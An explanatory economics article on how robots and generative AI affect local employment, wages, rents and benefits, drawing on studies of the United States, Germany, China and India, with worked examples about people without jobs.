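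The productivity effect depends on how much cheaper the machine is:

cost saving = 1 − (cost of the machine doing a task ÷ cost of a worker doing it)

If the software cost 90 per cent as much as the workers, the centre might still replace 20 people, but it would save only $100,000. A technology that costs slightly less than the workers it replaces can therefore leave workers worse off than one that costs much less.

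Employers may also create new tasks, such as checking the software's answers. Where the new jobs appear depends on the technology. About two-thirds of the cost of robots goes to specialist firms that install, program and maintain them, and Acemoglu and Restrepo describe these firms as local. AI software arrives over the internet, so less of the call centre's spending on it is likely to stay nearby.

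| Effect | Where people feel it | What it means for someone without a job |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement of tasks | Where the replaced workers live | More competition for vacancies, lower rents |
| Lower prices | Wherever the customers live | Cheaper services |
| New tasks | Where employers choose to hire | Vacancies, if they have the skills |
| Higher profits and pay at the maker | Where owners and staff live | Some service jobs, higher rents |

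### What robots did to local jobs

Acemoglu and Restrepo studied robots that need no human operator and that a firm can reprogram for different manual tasks, such as welding or packing. The United States added about one of these robots per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007. Carmakers had 38 per cent of them and electronics firms had 15 per cent.

Acemoglu and Restrepo used a shift-share measure, which combined each area's earlier mix of industries with the spread of robots through the same industries in European countries that were ahead of the United States in adopting them. They did this because directly comparing places with many and few robots could mislead, since a factory may automate when it is already in trouble. The data covered 19 industries and 722 commuting zones, according to MIT Sloan.

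One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people with jobs by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77 per cent, compared with an area with no exposure to robots. In an area with 100,000 adults and 65,000 jobs, 65 more robots would leave about 390 fewer people in work, or six per robot.

Some of those six workers had never worked near a robot. Employment also fell in construction, shops and personal services, as one would expect from the local job multiplier in reverse, because factory workers with less to spend support fewer local jobs.

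People elsewhere gained from cheaper goods and higher profits. After including these gains, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate a national loss of about 0.2 percentage points of employment and 0.42 per cent of wages, or 3.3 workers per robot. The national job loss is about half the local one. The national figures are less certain than the local ones because they depend on a model of how areas trade and share profits.

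The local results hold up well. Areas with more exposure to robots were not already doing worse between 1970 and 1990, and the car industry alone does not explain the losses. A slump that hit the same industries in Europe and America could still be mistaken for an effect of robots, but the researchers tested several such explanations and rejected them. They found no similar losses from other machinery, information technology or productivity growth in general. That fits Hornbeck and Moretti's finding that cities gained jobs when their factories became more productive.

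Later studies suggest that the losses depend on the country. In Germany, Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021) found that new service jobs fully offset the factory jobs that robots replaced. Existing factory workers often moved to new tasks at the same plant, and young people entering the labour market bore most of the losses. *AI and Labor Market Outcomes* (Fang, Lin and Liu, 2026) summarises a study of China by Zhang and Feng (2026), which found that automation reduced employment and wages overall, especially for men and low-skilled workers, but increased job opportunities for women.

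### Why people stay where jobs disappear

When a city loses jobs, graduates tend to leave and people without degrees tend to stay. The usual explanation is that moving is harder for people with less education. *The Incidence of Local Labor Demand Shocks* (Notowidigdo, 2020) found that they also have less reason to leave, because falling rents and rising government benefits make up for much of what they lose.

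He studied 215 American metropolitan areas between 1980 and 2000, using a shift-share instrument for general changes in the demand for labour. Where demand was growing, an extra 1 per cent of predicted job growth raised the population by about 3.8 per cent. Where demand was falling, a further fall had no detectable effect on population.

Housing explains most of this difference. Homes built in a boom remain when the jobs go, and they become cheap enough to keep people there. In Notowidigdo's model, a 20 per cent rise in house prices increases the housing supply by 24 per cent, while a 20 per cent fall reduces it by only 7 per cent.

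His estimates give a rough account of what a 1 per cent fall in demand does to the average renter without a degree.

| | Change | Share of income or spending | Effect on living standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay, including pay lost by people who stop working | −0.52% | 95% | −0.49% |
| Food stamps and income support | +2.4% | 5% | +0.12% |
| Rent | −0.84% | 34% | +0.29% |
| Total | | | −0.08% |

On these figures, lower rents and higher benefits offset more than four-fifths of the lost pay on average, but the effects differ from person to person. A worker who loses a job loses far more than 0.5 per cent of income, while a retired renter loses no pay and gains the full 0.29 per cent from lower rent. Home values fall by about 0.7 per cent. Notowidigdo's model leaves out this loss to homeowners because it treats everyone as a renter.

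Moving costs were similar for people with and without degrees, at about 17 per cent of a year's income for the next person to leave once a tenth of a city's people have gone. This estimate includes attachment to the place as well as the expense of moving. When Notowidigdo simulated replacing benefits with a subsidy that halved moving costs, more low-skilled people left declining cities.

People who lose a job and stay in the area may never work again. Notowidigdo notes that people who start receiving federal disability insurance rarely leave it. Danny Yagan found that people in areas hit hard by the Great Recession were still less likely to work years later.

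Benefits may also offset less of the loss today than before 2000. A 2025 federal law attached work requirements to health coverage, and these are hardest to meet where jobs have just disappeared. Retired renters could also lose if a shrinking tax base led the city to cut their bus route or clinic.

### AI and American office jobs

Robots mostly replaced manual work in factories, but generative AI can do office work. *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) compares American occupations before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. It covers industries such as finance, information and professional services, and ranks occupations by the share of their tasks that language models can do or speed up.

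By 2025, median hourly pay in highly exposed occupations had fallen by 4.9 per cent relative to pay in barely exposed ones. Employment did not measurably change. Junior staff lost the most, as their pay in new positions had fallen by about 7.5 per cent in relative terms by 2026. The effect on senior staff was not statistically significant.

Exposed workers were no more likely than before to leave their jobs and stay out of work, but they changed employers less often. The share moving directly to another job each year fell by 2.8 percentage points, more than a quarter of its earlier level. Fewer vacancy chains could then reach people without work, though Azar and colleagues did not test this.

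Their data on job moves come from online CVs and professional profiles, so a graduate who never gets a first office job cannot appear as someone who lost one. Researchers at the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US calculate that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its trend from 2005 to 2019 would predict (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). They attribute the gap mainly to this kind of loss, in which people are not hired in the first place.

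White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job advertisements in industries that use AI widely was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–2026 average. The entry-level share in the economy as a whole hardly changed.

The estimated size of the jobs gap depends heavily on which years are used as the baseline. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) puts it at 2.3 million, based on hiring patterns from 2010 to 2019. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Levanon extends the growth of 2015 to 2019 and gets about 3 million, though he would accept 2 million as a cautious figure. Both estimates come from people at the Burning Glass Institute, where Levanon is chief economist.

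It is also unclear how much of the gap AI caused. Companies hired too many people in 2021 and 2022, and higher interest rates then made expansion more expensive. According to Axios, employers began cutting back in 2023 and found they could manage with fewer staff before AI added to the savings. The decline started only months after ChatGPT appeared, so AI probably did not cause its first stage.

People without degrees may have been affected less than graduates. *What's the truth about the blue-collar job 'boom'?* (Guastella, 2026) discusses a Burning Glass analysis showing that the unemployment gap between non-graduates and graduates has narrowed. However, the gap can narrow because graduates are doing worse, without any improvement for non-graduates. Graduates who can't find office work may then apply for shop and restaurant jobs, competing with less qualified people who don't have jobs.

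None of these figures compares one American city with another. A national shortfall of 1.5 million jobs could be spread across the country or concentrated in a few office districts, with very different effects on local shops and rents.

### Two results from Chinese cities

Chinese researchers have studied the effects of AI by place, with results that at first seem to conflict.

*Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used almost 5 million job advertisements from 2018 to 2024. The researchers asked five language models to assess how far AI could do the tasks in each occupation, then calculated how exposed each neighbourhood's jobs were to AI. The most exposed neighbourhoods were central districts full of technology, finance and business services.

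These neighbourhoods kept attracting skilled workers, but wages there stagnated or fell. After 2022, a neighbourhood whose 2018 exposure was one standard deviation higher had advertised wages about 13 per cent lower than they would otherwise have been. The researchers suggest that AI made skilled tasks easier for others to do while educated workers crowded into the same districts.

The timing weakens the case made by He and colleagues. Wages in the most exposed neighbourhoods peaked in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in mainland China when it was released. The estimated effect was clearest in 2023 and no longer statistically significant in 2024. They allowed for the pandemic, the property slump and tighter regulation of technology firms, but their second method, a shift-share instrument, failed a test of whether wages had been following similar paths across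 neighbourhoods beforehand.

Fang and colleagues found that wages were higher where AI hiring was stronger. They matched 1.6 million advertisements for AI jobs to a national survey of workers from 2016 to 2022. An extra 1,000 advertisements in a city was associated with wages 0.2 to 0.3 per cent higher, or about 100 to 150 yuan a year for the average worker. Women gained 0.5 to 0.7 per cent, mostly in clerical, service and production jobs, while men had no measurable gain. The benefits were detectable only in the main AI centres.

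Fang and colleagues counted jobs for people who build or work with AI, and their wage data end in the year ChatGPT came out. The study by He and colleagues measured how much existing work AI could do, and the fall in wages it found came later. Both studies' results could be true of the same city, since AI firms can raise demand for workers while their products lower the pay of office staff nearby. San Francisco's reported job losses in 2025 would fit this pattern.

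Neither study shows what happened to residents without jobs. Fang and colleagues included only people aged 18 to 60 who earned wages outside farming, and adjusted their pay for national prices instead of local rents. The Beijing study used wages that employers advertised in a neighbourhood, but the people who work there may live an hour away. In India, Copestake and colleagues (2024) found that firms adopting AI hired fewer people for other jobs, which would also reduce openings for people without jobs.

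### When computing replaces payroll

An AI company may bring less work to its home city than an ordinary software company with the same revenue, because it spends more on computing. That money pays for chips, electricity and data centres, mostly outside the city, and data centres employ few people once they open.

Meta, which is based near San Francisco and owns Facebook, is an example of a company whose capital spending has grown faster than its workforce. According to its annual reports, revenue grew from $86 billion in 2020 to $164.5 billion in 2024, and the number of employees rose from 58,604 to 74,067. Capital spending, much of it on servers and data centres, rose from about $16 billion to $39 billion, or from roughly $270,000 to $530,000 per employee. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so a company that mainly develops AI may have a different balance between capital spending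 and staff.

The table compares two invented firms with $1 billion in revenue each. It uses Bartik and Sotherland's estimate of 1.9 extra jobs per high-tech job in an established cluster, and Bartik's estimate that non-employed residents get 3 per cent of new jobs in a booming area.

| | Software firm | AI firm |
|---|---|---|
| Local payroll | $500 million | $150 million |
| Computing bought elsewhere | $100 million | $600 million |
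| Staff at $250,000 each | 2,000 | 600 |
| Extra local jobs | 3,800 | 1,140 |
| Non-employed residents who find work | 174 | 52 |

This example is an inference rather than a measured result, and its multiplier predates the surge in spending on AI computing. The example leaves the multiplier unchanged because each engineer still eats out and visits the dentist, even though computing reduces the number of engineers per dollar of revenue. If AI staff earn more than other engineers, each of them may support more local jobs. Shareholders who live in the city can also support local jobs when they sell shares.

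The multiplier would shrink if local businesses automated too. If an engineer's household spends $60,000 a year on local services and half of that becomes wages, the money supports about one $40,000 job, counting later rounds of spending. If clinics, shops and law firms use AI for reception and paperwork, and only 40 per cent becomes wages, the same $60,000 supports about three-quarters of a job. Lower prices could offset some of that loss by attracting more customers.

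### Cheaper services or lower rent?

People without jobs also gain from AI as consumers, wherever they live. Suppose a renter spends $25,000 a year, including 5 per cent on services such as tax advice and tutoring. If AI cut the price of those services by 20 per cent, she would save $250 a year. But if she lives in an AI hub with scarce housing and spends $8,500 of her budget on rent, a 3.6 per cent rent rise would cost her about $310 a year, more than she saves.

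Many retired and disabled people would not keep even the $250. Social Security and SSI payments follow national prices, so cheaper services mean smaller increases in these payments. If the saving lowers the national price index by 1 per cent, a recipient with average spending habits gains nothing once her payments adjust. Unemployment benefit and most private pensions do not follow prices, so people who live on them would keep the saving.

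The table shows how this renter's yearly purchasing power changes in three places. The last row uses Notowidigdo's estimate of how much rents fall when demand for labour drops by 5 per cent.

| Place | Income fixed in dollars | Income tied to national prices |
|---|---|---|
| AI hub, rents up 3.6% | −$60 | −$310 |
| City with no change in jobs or rents | +$250 | 0 |
| City losing jobs, rents down 4.2% | +$610 | +$360 |

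By these numbers, renters who can't or don't want to work would be best off in a city that loses jobs but keeps its public services, while retired homeowners would be better off in one that gains jobs.

If having a job would leave a job-seeker in the declining city $15,000 a year better off, she would lose overall if her chance of having one fell by more than about 4 percentage points. Notowidigdo's average estimate implies that a 5 per cent drop in demand lowers the employment rate by about 0.45 points. If all of that fell on the one adult in twenty who was looking for work, each job-seeker's chance of having a job would fall by about 9 points, a loss worth $1,350 a year. Cheaper services and lower rent would cover less than half of this.

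Some benefits of AI don't appear in a household's budget. A carer may get free help with a benefits form, and a blind man can have his post read aloud. People don't need to live near an AI company to get this help, but it doesn't give them money for rent.

Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents on economic policy, argues that governments should use the revenue from AI-driven productivity to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. Irwin and Brown report that he prefers this to relying on cash payments for people who lose work. The new jobs would help some job-seekers directly, and a disabled woman who could not take one might still benefit if it meant someone was available to care for her.
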